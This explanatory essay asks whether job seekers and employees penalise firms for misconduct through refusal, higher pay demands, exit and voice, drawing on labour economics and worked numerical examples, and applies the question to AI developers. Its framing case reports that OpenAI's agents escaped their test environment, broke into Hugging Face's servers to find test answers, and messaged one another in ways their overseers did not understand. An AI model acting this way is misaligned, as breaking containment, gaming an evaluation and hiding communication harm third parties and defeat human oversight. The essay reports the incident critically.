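# How Employees and Job Seekers Penalise Employers for Misconduct, and Whether This Constrains AI Developers

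## What workers can do when their employer is exposed

When the public learns that a company has lied, broken the law or put people in danger, some potential applicants look for jobs elsewhere. Some employees ask for more money, some resign, and some stay and argue. Economists and management scholars study whether these reactions punish misconduct and whether they deter it. Companies that build advanced AI are a recent and possibly unusual case.

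In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack. The AI agents in the test (models that can take actions on computers) escaped their isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its own models had carried it out. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a longer account published in August, OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and promised to isolate its models more strictly and monitor them more closely. OpenAI's employees, and people considering job offers from it, then had to decide how to respond.

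### Refusal, higher pay, exit and voice

A job seeker can decline to apply to a firm or turn down its offer, which is called refusal. Someone who dislikes the firm's conduct but would accept it for more money can ask for higher pay. The extra pay a firm must offer because workers dislike something about it is a wage premium. In the standard economic model, its size depends on the marginal worker, the last person the firm must persuade to fill its posts. An employee can leave, which is exit, or try to change the firm from inside by objecting, petitioning, organising or reporting, which is voice. A talent sanction is any harm a firm suffers because workers or applicants respond to its exposed misconduct in any of these ways.

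The terms exit and voice come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which dealt with firms, organisations and states in decline. Their customers and members can leave (exit), which is the mechanism economists know best, or complain and press for change (voice), which economists had mostly left to political science. Loyalty is an attachment that delays exit and gives members a reason to speak up while they stay. Their complaints carry more weight because they might still leave, but once the sharpest critics have gone, fewer people are left to complain.

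Refusing a job fits this scheme fairly well, as exit by someone who has not yet joined. Demanding higher pay is harder to place, because a worker who takes the premium neither leaves nor objects, and the employer continues the practice at a somewhat higher cost.

Hirschman (1980), in an essay that shares the main title of his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, decided that he had claimed too little for voice. He had treated it as a chore, because it takes time and effort and people are tempted to let others complain for them. He now argued that people can find taking part rewarding in itself when the matter affects the public interest. For example, customers stop buying a food product that starts to taste worse, but they protest if it is a health hazard. He also expected voice to matter where nobody yet knows how to do the thing well, because the producer needs detailed criticism to learn.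 The safety of advanced AI meets both conditions, so on Hirschman's reasoning an AI company that alarms its staff should expect a good deal of argument as well as resignations.

The joint statement that AI workers published in the summer of 2026 only superficially supports him, because it was hardly a protest against an employer over misconduct. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) a week after OpenAI's admission. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported 1,134 signatories on 28 July, and the count later reached 1,171. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of deliberately pacing automated AI development, and demanded nothing of any employer. OpenAI's chief scientist signed, and OpenAI itself agreed that development might need pacing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's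 *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire report. The statement is about the risk that AI will soon speed up its own development, and doesn't mention the breach.

David Robinson responded more pointedly, by resigning and criticising OpenAI in public. By his own account, he led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied the company's major launches. He left after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch's report of the essay, Robinson pointed to the Hugging Face breach and argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing products and then repairing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures", on a scale that grows with the systems. OpenAI answered that it continues to improve its safety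 measures. Robinson then took his complaint about the company's culture to NPR, the American public radio network, in an interview with Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

If he had left without a word, OpenAI would still have faced a replacement cost, meaning what a firm spends and loses in filling the post of someone who leaves, but it would not have faced an argument. Hirschman thought this a serious weakness of exit on its own, and contrasted the detailed information that voice carries with the "bareness and blankness of silent exit". He also described how exit can fail to reveal even that customers are dissatisfied. When they switch between equally unsatisfactory suppliers, each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones. The same could happen with researchers if those unhappy about safety at one AI company move to a second,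 while the second company's unhappy researchers move to the first. Neither company would end up short of staff.

In the essay, Hirschman also corrects his book's assumption that people lose little by leaving unless loyalty holds them back. He came to see that people who feel no loyalty can also lose a lot. His example was a manufacturer that has spent time and money training a specialised supplier and would have to start again with another. An employee with unvested shares, or with knowledge that is useful only inside one company, is in much the same position. Staying after a scandal is therefore poor evidence that an employee approves of what the firm did.

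### From exposure to deterrence

Deterrence means that a firm avoids misconduct because it expects a penalty. This requires much more than penalising the firm after its misconduct is exposed, and five things have to happen in turn for a talent sanction to deter. In a hypothetical example, a battery maker's engineers find that a new cell sometimes catches fire, but its managers alter the test results and ship it anyway.

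1. The misconduct becomes known. If the engineers have signed confidentiality agreements and the fires look like careless charging, nobody outside has anything to object to.
2. Workers judge it wrong. The staff may hear about the altered results and accept the managers' explanation that the original test was absurdly harsh.
3. Enough of them act. Two hundred engineers may be appalled and three resign, because the others have mortgages or are waiting for someone else to go first.
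4. The firm bears the cost. Thirty may resign when jobs are scarce, and the company fills every post within a month at the old salary.
5. Managers connect the cost to the conduct and change it. The posts may stand empty for a year while the managers blame the factory's remote location, offer a bigger relocation allowance and go on altering test results.

The chain breaks if any link fails, so it can be unlikely to hold even when each link is likely to. If each of the five links had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold about one time in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). A survey in which most applicants reject a dishonest employer is therefore evidence of workers' judgement and weaker evidence of what they would do, but it doesn't show whether the employer would notice.

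Managers must also consider the penalty before any misconduct is exposed. Suppose that altering the results saves the battery maker $50 million and that the chance of discovery is one in four. A manager who thinks only about money won't alter them if he expects discovery to cost more than $200 million in fines, lost sales and lost staff. A higher cost of discovery can make honesty more profitable, but it also makes concealment more valuable, because workers can respond only to what they find out.

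This makes deterrence hard to study. Where it works, the managers never alter the results, so no scandal follows and nobody resigns. Researchers can study only the scandals that deterrence failed to prevent. Such studies can measure how large a talent sanction is, but it is much harder to observe whether fear of the sanction keeps other firms honest.

The Hugging Face case became public quickly, but it was unclear whether employees would judge it to be misconduct. No one at OpenAI had told the agents to attack another company, and OpenAI's first statement quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanking it for its collaboration. But Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. OpenAI said that in late May an internal team had seen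 an agent using an improvised message board, as well as forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not know what the agents' messages to one another meant. Employees could see this as negligence or as an honest accident in an unfamiliar situation, and only those who saw negligence would have misconduct to respond to.

### Telling a sanction from other losses

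Some employees leave a firm after a scandal for reasons that have little to do with right and wrong. Suppose the battery maker's fraud comes out, its share price halves and it lays off a tenth of its staff. An engineer might leave because her share options are now worthless, or because she expects to lose her job in the next round of cuts. One way to tell whether her departure is a sanction on the firm's conduct is to ask whether she would still have left if something other than fraud, such as a failed product, had caused the same layoffs and fall in share price. She would have, so her departure harms the firm but is not a sanction for altering the tests.

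Only workers who respond to the conduct itself can penalise a firm when investors and regulators do nothing. Workers who leave because the share price has fallen add to a punishment that someone else has begun. A calculating manager might still treat both kinds of departure alike, since both follow from getting caught.

Real data seldom cleanly separate departures prompted by misconduct from those prompted by its financial consequences. Mark DesJardine and Forrest Briscoe, who study management at Dartmouth and Cornell, compared regulatory penalties with job moves at 735 large US firms between 2013 and 2020. They found that voluntary departures rose after a penalty, according to Tuck School of Business' *Corporate Scandals Increase Employee Turnover, Study Finds*. But a penalty can reveal misconduct to employees and impose a financial cost on the firm at the same time, and either could prompt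 someone to leave. The leavers tended to join firms in the same industry with cleaner recent records. DesJardine and Briscoe interpret this as sorting, in which workers who object to a practice move to firms without it, while those who don't object move to firms with it. This is better evidence than a count of resignations alone, but it is not decisive, because a firm with a clean record may also be healthier and have more vacancies.

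Some employees leave an exposed firm to protect their own careers. Stigma by association is a career penalty for people who worked at such a firm but did nothing wrong, and a person may resign to escape it without holding any strong view of what the firm did. The resignation still counts as a talent sanction because the exposed misconduct caused it. However, this motive exists only if future employers would hold the misconduct against people who worked there.

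### AI developers and their promises

Frontier AI developers are the companies building the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Disputes about their conduct often concern a safety commitment, which is a developer's public promise about how it will test, secure, limit or disclose its models. One example is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published policy for handling severe risks from its models. Another is OpenAI's commitment to embed outside safety auditors in the organisation. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that three safety staff urged OpenAI to honour this commitment after it had dismissed them.

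Fines may do little to enforce such promises. A company that breaks a voluntary commitment may not have broken any law, in which case regulators can't fine it. Even when they can, a rich company can often pay the fine and move on. Tuck School of Business gives the example of Abbott Laboratories, which, judging by its balance sheet, absorbed a $1.6 billion penalty for illegally marketing a drug.

Customers are not much better placed to respond. The July breach harmed another company, and OpenAI reported that it did not affect OpenAI's products or its customers' data. To boycott OpenAI, customers would have had to give up a service that still worked for them, for the sake of strangers, and probably switch to a rival they knew no more about.

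Employees see more of what goes on inside an AI company than outsiders do, and the company needs them to build its next model. One view is that this gives the talent market real power to punish misconduct, because an exposed firm must pay more or settle for weaker recruits, and managers who foresee that will behave better. Sceptics reply that the firm can pay a modest premium and hire people who do not mind the misconduct. For AI developers, the disagreement is over whether researchers are scarce and mobile enough to raise that premium to a level that changes how firms behave. Generous pay, belief in the work and the automation of research may leave them with less leverage than they seem to have, in which case more would depend on employees speaking up.

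## The case that talent markets punish misconduct

The view that talent markets punish misconduct rests on the old economic idea that employers must pay extra for work people dislike. Adam Smith's example was the public hangman, who earned more because his work was obnoxious. Economists call the extra pay a compensating wage differential and have mostly looked for it in dangerous, dirty or repetitive jobs. The argument treats an employer's dishonesty as another reason to dislike a job.

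### When a wage is high enough

The standard model comes from the economist Sherwin Rosen. *Equalizing wage differentials* (Williams 2015), a set of MIT lecture notes, presents a simple version with two kinds of job, clean ones and dirty ones with particles in the air. The workers are equally productive and differ only in how much they mind the dirt. Some amount of extra pay would make the two jobs equally attractive to each worker. She takes the dirty job if the extra pay it offers is more than that amount, and otherwise takes the clean one.

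With misconduct in place of dirt, a worker accepts a job at an exposed firm if

w ≥ v + m

Here w is the yearly wage the firm offers, v is what her best alternative job is worth to her per year, and m is the extra yearly pay that would exactly compensate her for working at a firm with this record. Part of m is moral, because she doesn't want to help people who falsify safety tests, and the rest is reputational, because she expects a worse career afterwards or awkward questions from friends. If v is $90,000 and m is $6,000, she will accept $96,000 and refuse $95,000.

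For anyone who doesn't know about the misconduct, m is zero. Exposure raises m but leaves w and v unchanged, so the firm first loses the people who only slightly preferred it to their next-best job. Fewer people are then willing to work there at any given wage, which economists call a shift in labour supply.

The shift can be large even when m is modest. Suppose a firm pays $90,000 and its potential recruits value their best alternatives at $92,000 on average, spread along a bell curve with a standard deviation of $4,000. About 31 per cent of them would accept its offer. If a scandal then gives everyone an m of $4,000, only the 7 per cent or so whose best alternative is worth $86,000 or less will still accept. The firm has to raise its wage to $94,000 to get back to 31 per cent. This calculation assumes that everyone minds equally. If many recruits don't mind at all, a much smaller rise may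 be enough.

Even a worker without much of a conscience can have a positive m. In one experiment by Vanessa Burbano of Columbia University, prospective workers who were told about an employer's social responsibility bid 44 per cent less for the same position, according to Columbia Business School. Her survey data suggested a selfish motive. Workers took the message as a sign that the employer was trustworthy and would treat them fairly, she explains in *Can Companies Pay Less by Doing Good*, an article for ARCS, a research alliance on corporate sustainability. By the same reasoning, someone who doesn't care that a firm cheats its customers may still worry that it will cheat her out of a bonus. However, Burbano tested good news, and bad news about a familiar employer might change the pay that workers ask for by a quite different amount.

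### Respect as part of the pay

In *What price the moral high ground?*, the Cornell economist Robert Frank compares writing advertisements for a product known to cause serious health problems with writing them for the United Way, an American charity. The two jobs differ only in their effect on other people. At equal salaries, too many people would apply to the charity and too few to the other employer, so the other employer would have to pay more than the charity to fill its posts. Frank models a worker's satisfaction as depending on both income and the social responsibility that people attribute to the job, so workers will give up some income for a job they can respect.

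Frank used this idea to answer Milton Friedman's argument that managers who pursue social goals are spending other people's money. On Friedman's account, these managers' firms have higher costs than their rivals, which suggests that competition should eventually drive them out. In *Can Socially Responsible Firms Survive in a Competitive Environment?*, Frank replied that many people prefer to deal with responsible firms, even when they realise that their own choice is too small to affect the outcome. If cleaner production costs a firm $3,000 per worker and its staff accept $3,000 less in pay, the firm can match its rivals' prices. In a later essay, *Ruthless Self-Interest Is Not a Good Business Strategy*, Frank judged that this recruiting advantage is probably the main way responsible firms overcome their higher costs.

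A firm that has enjoyed this discount loses it when its misconduct is exposed. People who accepted lower pay because they respected the firm now want at least the going rate, and some will want more. A firm with a good name therefore has more to lose from a scandal than one that has always paid the going rate.

Frank looked for the discount among recent Cornell graduates. He matched their salaries to their courses and grades, and asked Cornell students to rate employers and occupations for social responsibility. Nyborg and Zhang (2011) report in *Is corporate social responsibility associated with lower wages?* that he found those rated less responsible paid substantially more to graduates of the same sex with similar academic records. It is hard to be sure that the extra pay compensated graduates for moral discomfort, because a job in tobacco advertising may also have longer hours or a richer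 employer than a job at a charity.

Nyborg and Zhang's own study shows how much this can matter. They combined official wage records for more than 100,000 full-time employees in Norway with surveys of students and young professionals. Respondents named the firms they would most like to work for and ticked the qualities they associated with each, including social responsibility. Firms with a more responsible reputation paid less. But for men the estimated discount fell by more than two fifths once the researchers allowed for industry, presumably because health care has a better reputation than oil and mining. In a fuller model, they estimated that men earned 18 per cent less at a firm that everyone associated with responsibility than at one that nobody did, while for women the difference was only about 6 per cent. Nyborg and Zhang also had no data on firms that nobody wanted to work for, which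 would probably include the most disgraced employers.

Estimates like these can also be too low. Williams explains that people with high earning power can accept lower pay for a pleasant or respectable job. The disliked jobs then go to people who would have earned less anywhere, which hides part of the premium. Researchers reduced this problem by following the same workers from job to job, but then ran into other biases. Lavetti (2023) reviews this work in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets* and calls the model a cornerstone of labour economics, but reports persistent doubts about the credibility of the estimates. Frank's claim that people trade pay for respect is plausible, and the wage studies mostly support it, but they don't establish how much pay people give up.

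### Why the best staff should be hardest to keep

Job-search theory also predicts that workers who get offers most often will react most to misconduct. In this theory, offers arrive one at a time, and the lowest wage a worker will accept depends on how soon she expects something better. Someone who gets a call from a recruiter every week can probably be choosier than someone who has been looking for eight months.

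Two employees who object equally strongly to a firm's misconduct may respond differently simply because their alternatives differ. For example, a technician might earn $15,000 a year more than he could get elsewhere, while an engineer has a rival offer within $1,000 of her salary. If a scandal gives both of them an m of $5,000, the technician stays because he is still $10,000 better off, but the engineer leaves or asks for a rise of at least $4,000. People with good alternatives also tend to be harder to replace, because other employers want the same skills.

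*Firm Reputation and the Labor Market* (2019), a study of corporate scandals that used data from the jobs website Glassdoor, fits this prediction. It reports that scandals put off job seekers with advanced degrees more than others, and that pay rose most for highly educated staff. According to Columbia Business School, Burbano likewise found that better-qualified and higher-performing workers were willing to give up the extra pay they would otherwise have demanded.

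A firm that behaves badly may also lose the people it can most easily trust, because Frank's argument implies that honest people are among those who care most about whom they work for. Frank asks readers to think of someone outside their family who would certainly return a lost envelope containing $10,000 in cash and marked with the reader's address, and most people can name someone. An employer would pay well for such a person in any job where nobody can check the work.

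*Do responsible employers attract responsible employees?*, Karine Nyborg's research review for IZA World of Labor, describes a laboratory experiment that gives this some support. Participants could join a blue group and receive an extra 50 Norwegian kroner (about 7 euros), or join a red group and have the 50 kroner go to the Red Cross. In groups of three, they then chose how much of their own money to share. The experimenters doubled whatever a person shared and divided it equally among the three, so each contributor got back only two thirds of what she gave. Members of red groups shared more and kept sharing over repeated rounds, while cooperation in the blue groups quickly collapsed. A firm that repels people who cooperate like this could end up with staff who do worse work, a loss that wouldn't appear in its figures for pay or turnover. But 7 euros is little compared with what is at stake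 in a career decision, and the experiment involved no misconduct.

### Adding up the cost

The costs that a firm can count make up the following sum:

T = (N × a × t) + (D × R) + L

T is the talent sanction in dollars. N is the number of staff who receive the wage premium, a is the premium per person per year, and t is the number of years it lasts. D is the number of extra departures, R is the replacement cost of each, and L is the loss from unfilled posts. A firm that raises pay immediately will have fewer resignations and vacancies, so adding the cost of a full pay rise to the cost of the departures it prevented would overstate T.

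A firm that raises pay to keep workers who object to its conduct usually has to raise it for many others too. Heckman (2023), in lecture slides on imperfect competition between employers, explains that employers can't observe how much each worker likes or dislikes the firm, so they can't pay each person the least he or she would accept. Suppose 300 of a firm's 1,000 engineers want an extra $6,000 a year to stay. The firm can't identify them by asking, because the other 700 would claim to be upset too. Raising everyone's pay would cost $6 million a year, compared with $1.8 million for the objectors alone.

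For the sanction to deter a manager who cares only about money, the expected penalties must exceed the gain:

p × (T + F) > G

Here p is the probability that the misconduct becomes public, F is every other penalty, such as fines, compensation and lost sales, and G is what the firm gains by misbehaving. Rosen's model contains a special case of this condition, in which firms clean up their workplaces when doing so costs less per worker than the wage premium for dirty work. In that case p equals 1, since everyone can see the dirt, and the premium is the only penalty.

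The battery maker in the earlier example gains $50 million and has a one in four chance of being found out. Suppose it also has 1,000 engineers and that exposure would cost it $43 million in talent. All these figures are invented.

| Cost after exposure | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Extra pay | 1,000 engineers × $6,000 × 3 years | $18 million |
| Extra departures | 150 engineers × $100,000 | $15 million |
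| Unfilled posts | 50 posts × $200,000 of lost output | $10 million |
| Talent sanction | | $43 million |

A one in four chance of losing $43 million is an expected loss of $10.75 million, so the talent sanction would have to be almost five times as large to deter a $50 million fraud by itself. If the firm also faced the same one in four chance of losing $170 million to fines, recalls and lost customers, the expected penalty without the talent sanction would be $42.5 million, and the fraud would still be profitable. Adding the talent sanction raises the expected penalty to $53.25 million, and the fraud loses money. The view is most convincing where other penalties already come close to deterring the firm and the talent sanction makes up the difference.

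### Whether managers foresee the cost and workers know enough

A manager who alters a test result may be thinking about this quarter's sales and not about next year's recruitment. The view's defenders can answer that executives do notice the connection, as several did in a survey cited by Frank. After a price-fixing scandal in the electrical industry, one said of recruitment that "the students really quiz us since the indictments". A railroad executive believed that the conduct of the old robber barons was still hurting his company. But these executives were looking back at harm that had already happened, and it is harder to plan for harm that may never happen. Delay further weakens the incentive to avoid misconduct. If the battery maker's $213 million in penalties came after five years and its managers discounted the future at 10 per cent a year, the expected penalty would be worth about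 $33 million today, and the fraud would again be profitable.

The argument also works if managers don't foresee these costs. If dishonest firms pay more for worse staff, they will have higher costs and may lose ground to honest rivals, even if no manager has worked out why. This is Frank's argument about competition in reverse, but it doesn't show that dishonest firms will fail. Nyborg writes in her review for IZA World of Labor that, in the long run, one might expect the costs of responsibility and the savings from it to cancel out, which would make both types of firm equally profitable. Responsible firms would then survive, as Frank hoped, but irresponsible firms would too.

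Workers may also know too little to punish misconduct. Rosen assumed perfect information on both sides of the market, which is reasonable for smoke in a factory but much less so for a falsified test. The condition for deterrence allows for some ignorance, since p is the chance that workers find out and a large enough penalty can make up for a small p. But if confidentiality agreements cut the battery maker's chance of exposure from 25 to 20 per cent, the expected penalty falls from $53.25 million to $42.6 million and the fraud becomes worth committing.

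Workers who know little about a firm can react more strongly when its misconduct comes out. Because they can't inspect the firm, they have to judge it by what they happen to learn, as Burbano's workers seem to have done, and a single proven lie may lead them to doubt its other promises. But they will judge by good publicity in the same way, so a firm that advertises its charity work can get cheaper labour without behaving any better. Nyborg points out that a reputation for responsibility is not the same as being responsible. She concludes that the public needs enough verifiable information about what companies do, and that governments may have to help provide it, for instance by supporting voluntary certification.

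## The case that talent markets price misconduct instead of preventing it

A firm might still be able to hire at the going wage even if everyone in the labour market knew exactly what it had done. Workers differ in how much they mind misconduct, and the firm only has to persuade enough of them to fill its posts. Sceptics of the talent sanction therefore expect people who don't mind to replace those who object, so that the firm carries on, paying either no wage premium or a modest one. It may also have fewer internal critics.

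### Only the marginal worker sets the premium

The economist Gary Becker worked out the logic in 1957 for a different problem, racial prejudice among employers. He treated prejudice as a distaste for contact with people of another race, which makes an employer behave as if a black worker cost more than the wage, as Chicago Booth's *Minding the Racial Wage Gap* explains. If there are enough unprejudiced employers to hire every black worker, no black worker has to work for a prejudiced one. Black workers then earn the same as white workers, but in completely segregated workplaces. In Becker's model, the wage gap depends on the most prejudiced employer that black workers still have to work for.

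The same reasoning applies when workers avoid a firm with a bad record. Suppose a firm has 300 jobs and 1,000 people qualified to fill them, all of whom would accept the going rate if its record were clean. After a scandal, 700 of them don't care. The other 300 want extra pay, with demands spread evenly from nothing to $30,000 a year. The firm fills every job from the 700 and pays no premium. If the objectors were twice as angry and demanded up to $60,000, the firm would still pay no premium, because it doesn't need to hire any of them.

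The firm has to pay a premium once it runs out of people who don't mind its misconduct. Throughout the table, the extra pay that objectors demand is spread evenly up to $30,000.

| Indifferent people available | Objectors | Posts | Objectors the firm must hire | Yearly premium per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 300 | 300 | 0 | $0 |
| 700 | 300 | 800 | 100 | $10,000 |
| 200 | 800 | 300 | 100 | $3,750 |
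| 200 | 300 | 300 | 100 | $10,000 |

To fill 800 posts, the firm needs the 100 least demanding objectors, and the last of them wants an extra $10,000 a year. The firm can't tell who objects, so it pays everyone that much, and $7 million of the $8 million annual bill goes to people who would have come without it. In the bottom row, 500 of the indifferent people are happy in other jobs and won't move. The number of indifferent candidates also varies by job, so a firm may have hundreds of accountants to choose from but only a handful of specialists.

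Becker's mechanism has some support in the setting he wrote about. *Prejudice and Wages* (Charles and Guryan, 2008) compared American states and found that black workers' relative wages were lower where the marginal white person was more prejudiced. The views of the most prejudiced people made no difference. Relative wages were also lower where black people made up more of the population, just as the premium in the example rises with the number of posts. But Charles and Guryan attributed about a quarter of the racial wage gap to prejudice, so sorting had not eliminated its effect on wages.

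### What firms pay for a bad name

In Switzerland, industries with a bad name seem to pay a good deal more than others, which they wouldn't need to do if indifferent workers were plentiful everywhere. In *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) asked people how immoral they thought working in various industries was and compared the ratings with wages in the Swiss Labour Force Survey from 2010 to 2016. They picked the first 20 industries themselves, which could have biased the result. For a second list of 50, research assistants who didn't know the hypothesis chose ten, and the researchers drew the other 40 at random.

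On the first list, with 32,638 wage observations, an industry that people rated one standard deviation more immoral paid 14.8 per cent more. On the second, with 47,935 observations, the premium was 7.4 per cent using ratings from 45 students and 9.1 per cent using ratings from 303 people broadly representative of the Swiss public. These estimates control for factors including workers' age, education and experience. In a separate comparison, weapons manufacturing, tobacco and gambling paid 12 to 29 per cent more than the rest of the economy.

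This is evidence against the extreme form of the sorting argument, in which the premium is zero. It fits the milder form, in which the firm pays the premium and carries on as before, because cigarette makers still make cigarettes. Schneider and colleagues point out that British American Tobacco and Philip Morris International have disclosed to shareholders and regulators that their image has made recruiting harder, and that tobacco companies have run image campaigns aimed at recruits. The companies presumably found this cheaper than giving up cigarettes.

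However, these are whole industries doing legal work that many people dislike, and they may differ from others in ways that the survey doesn't record. An engineer at a dishonest battery maker can move to an honest one without leaving the industry, but a tobacco worker who objects to tobacco has to leave the industry to avoid it. How pay changes after a scandal at a single firm is a separate question.

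Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026), in *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, asked whether firms with a good environmental reputation can pay less. They had 300 people rate 95 sectors for environmental sustainability and matched the ratings to official records of men in the Swedish private sector from 2001 to 2017. They focused on men because military enlistment tests had measured their ability. Workers in the top-rated fifth of sectors earned about 8 per cent less than similar workers in the same occupation in other sectors. For accountants the gap was about 12 per cent.

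The pay gap was about 5 per cent for people who moved between cleaner and less clean sectors, compared with nearly 10 per cent for people who stayed in one kind throughout. Sorting would produce this pattern if those who care most about the environment never leave the clean sectors, though the two groups may differ in other ways. Krueger and colleagues found no sign that workers in the cleaner sectors had shorter hours, and their pay grew too slowly to close the gap. Part of the gap may still reflect other differences between industries. Within an industry, the firm with the best environmental rating paid about 4 per cent less than the others, and only 1.6 per cent less when the researchers followed the same workers over time.

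Defenders of the talent sanction can reasonably call this gap a reward for good conduct. Whether it changes conduct depends on what good conduct costs, which Krueger and colleagues could not observe. As in Rosen's model, a firm cleans up only if that costs less than the extra wages. Suppose cleaning up would cost a polluting firm $20 million a year and cut its $100 million annual wage bill by 8 per cent. The firm will keep polluting and pay the extra $8 million in wages, so the labour market will have put a price on the pollution without preventing it.

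The Swedish results also complicate the claim that a firm with a bad reputation pays its largest wage premium to its best people. In an early draft of the study, Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2021) reported a larger wage gap for highly skilled workers. In the 2026 version, the gap falls from about 16 per cent near the bottom of the wage distribution to 3.3 per cent near the top. High pay isn't the same as high skill, and the smaller percentage can still be more money, since 3.3 per cent of $300,000 is $9,900 while 16 per cent of $30,000 is $4,800. But relative to their salaries, the best-paid staff appear to require the smallest premium.

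### Who takes the work, and why others refuse

Wage records can't show whether people avoid an industry because they think it wrong or because the work is unpleasant in some other way. Schneider and colleagues therefore also created labour markets in a laboratory. They first used a game to measure the scruples of 240 participants. Each person reported the roll of a die and earned more for a higher number, but a false report could cost another participant and a malaria charity money. Sixty-six people lied to earn more. The other 174, nearly all of whom told the truth, formed the scrupulous group.

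Participants then competed in groups of six for jobs advising a stranger which of ten options to choose. In 12 groups, the job was to recommend a good option. In the other 28, it was to recommend the one option that cost the stranger and the charity money, and to assure the stranger in writing that it would save the most children. The two jobs took the same effort. Over 15 rounds, almost everyone offered to do the honest job. The scrupulous offered to do the dishonest job 62 per cent of the time, and the liars 91 per cent. The liars were also 27 percentage points more likely to get it. Pay for the honest job settled near 2.9 Swiss francs, and the dishonest job paid about 2.6 francs more on average.

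The shortage of liars helps to explain this premium. An average group of six workers contained fewer than two liars, but there were about six jobs to fill. The computer-simulated employers had to pay enough to attract some scrupulous workers, and the liars received the higher pay too. Employers still filled fewer than four jobs per round on average, which reduced the amount of bad advice given. Refusal can therefore limit harm directly when few workers don't mind the misconduct.

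A few days before the experiment, nearly all the participants had said how willing they were to work for 26 well-known companies and in 20 industries. The liars were more willing than the scrupulous participants to work in places that other people rated immoral. These are only stated preferences, but they suggest that the sorting also happens outside the laboratory.

A scrupulous person might refuse a harmful job to reduce the harm, or only to avoid taking part in it. Schneider and colleagues separated the two motives in a second experiment with 354 people. Refusing could not reduce the harm, because employers always filled four jobs, using computerised workers if the human ones asked for too much. The harmful job was to pass on a false statement playing down gun deaths among American children, and to move money from a gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association, which campaigns against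 gun regulation. Anyone who took the job could give up 0.2 francs to move less money, which the computerised workers never did. Someone who cared only about reducing the harm should therefore have wanted the job.

Scrupulous participants were still less likely to offer to do the harmful job, doing so 79 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for the liars. In the last five rounds, the harmful job paid about 1.6 times as much as a mirror-image job that involved a true statement and moved money to the gun-safety group. One participant walked out and gave up substantial earnings, knowing that this would not change the final donations. Schneider and colleagues conclude that people mainly want to avoid being involved in immoral work, whatever the consequences.

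People refuse a job more dependably when they want to avoid taking part in misconduct themselves. A recruiter may well persuade someone who cares only about results by arguing that another person will do the job anyway, but that argument has much less force with someone who objects to taking part.

But the same motive makes refusal a weaker deterrent, because it gives people little reason to care what the firm does once they are no longer involved. Suppose 40 of the battery maker's engineers refuse to work on the cell that catches fire. They may demand a recall before they return if they want the fires to stop. But if they only want no part in it, the firm can transfer them to another product, give the work to people who don't mind and keep selling the cell. Engineers with this motive also have little reason to time their refusal to do the most damage, or to organise colleagues so that the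 firm can't replace them. And if the firm's reputation puts them off, reform may not bring them back until that reputation recovers, so the firm has less to gain from reforming.

The participants were mostly Zurich students playing for a few francs, so the experiments are better evidence of the motive than of its strength in a career decision. The researchers also showed each participant's photograph and employment record to the rest of the group, so some may have refused because others were watching. Those people might accept the same work at a firm whose misconduct was still secret.

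### When the objectors leave

Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* describes a case in which exit seems to have made things worse. Nigeria's state railway kept giving poor service even though customers could switch to lorries. Hirschman's explanation was that the customers most likely to complain were the ones who switched, while the railway could rely on public money and hardly felt the loss of their business.

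A firm will behave worse after its objectors leave only if the people who left would have resisted the next abuse, their resistance could have changed something, their replacements mind misconduct less, and losing them harms the firm too little to make managers reform.

The second experiment by Schneider and colleagues somewhat supports the idea that scrupulous people would have resisted. Across the harmful job and its beneficial mirror image, the scrupulous gave up 0.2 francs for a better result in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 16 per cent for the liars. Unexpectedly, people in the harmful job made this sacrifice about 34 per cent of the time, twice as often as people in the beneficial one. The harmful job's higher pay may explain part of the difference, which shrank to about 10 percentage points and lost statistical significance once the researchers allowed for wages. Some people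 may also have been making amends for taking the job. Either way, people who accept objectionable work are not always indifferent to how they do it, so a firm that replaces objectors with willing recruits may lose less resistance than the sorting argument implies.

Losing objectors can also make the next fraud harder to detect. Suppose the battery maker has five engineers, each with an independent 6 per cent chance of exposing altered test results. The chance that at least one exposes them is 1 − 0.94^5, or about 27 per cent. With the $213 million in penalties from the earlier example, the expected penalty is about $57 million, so a fraud that would gain the firm $50 million doesn't pay. If three of the five resign after a first scandal and the firm replaces them with people who would keep quiet, the chance of exposure falls to about 12 per cent and the expected penalty to about $25 million.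 The same fraud would then be profitable, even if recruiting the replacements cost $300,000, at $100,000 each.

The reply to Hirschman's warning is that people don't have to leave quietly. If one of the three engineers publishes what she knows about a fraud still in progress, exposure becomes certain and the firm faces the whole $213 million. Outsiders have some reason to believe her because she gave up her salary to say it. A public resignation, such as David Robinson's from OpenAI, can reach regulators, customers and job applicants who would never hear an objection raised in a meeting.

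Resigning and going public only partly replaces objecting from inside the company, though. The engineer can describe last year's tests, unless a confidentiality agreement stops her, but she won't see next year's. If she wants to stop the fires, she has a reason to speak, because resigning does little by itself. But if she only wanted no part in them, she achieved that by leaving, and going public would put her next job at risk.

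## Why AI developers might be more exposed than other firms, and why they might be less

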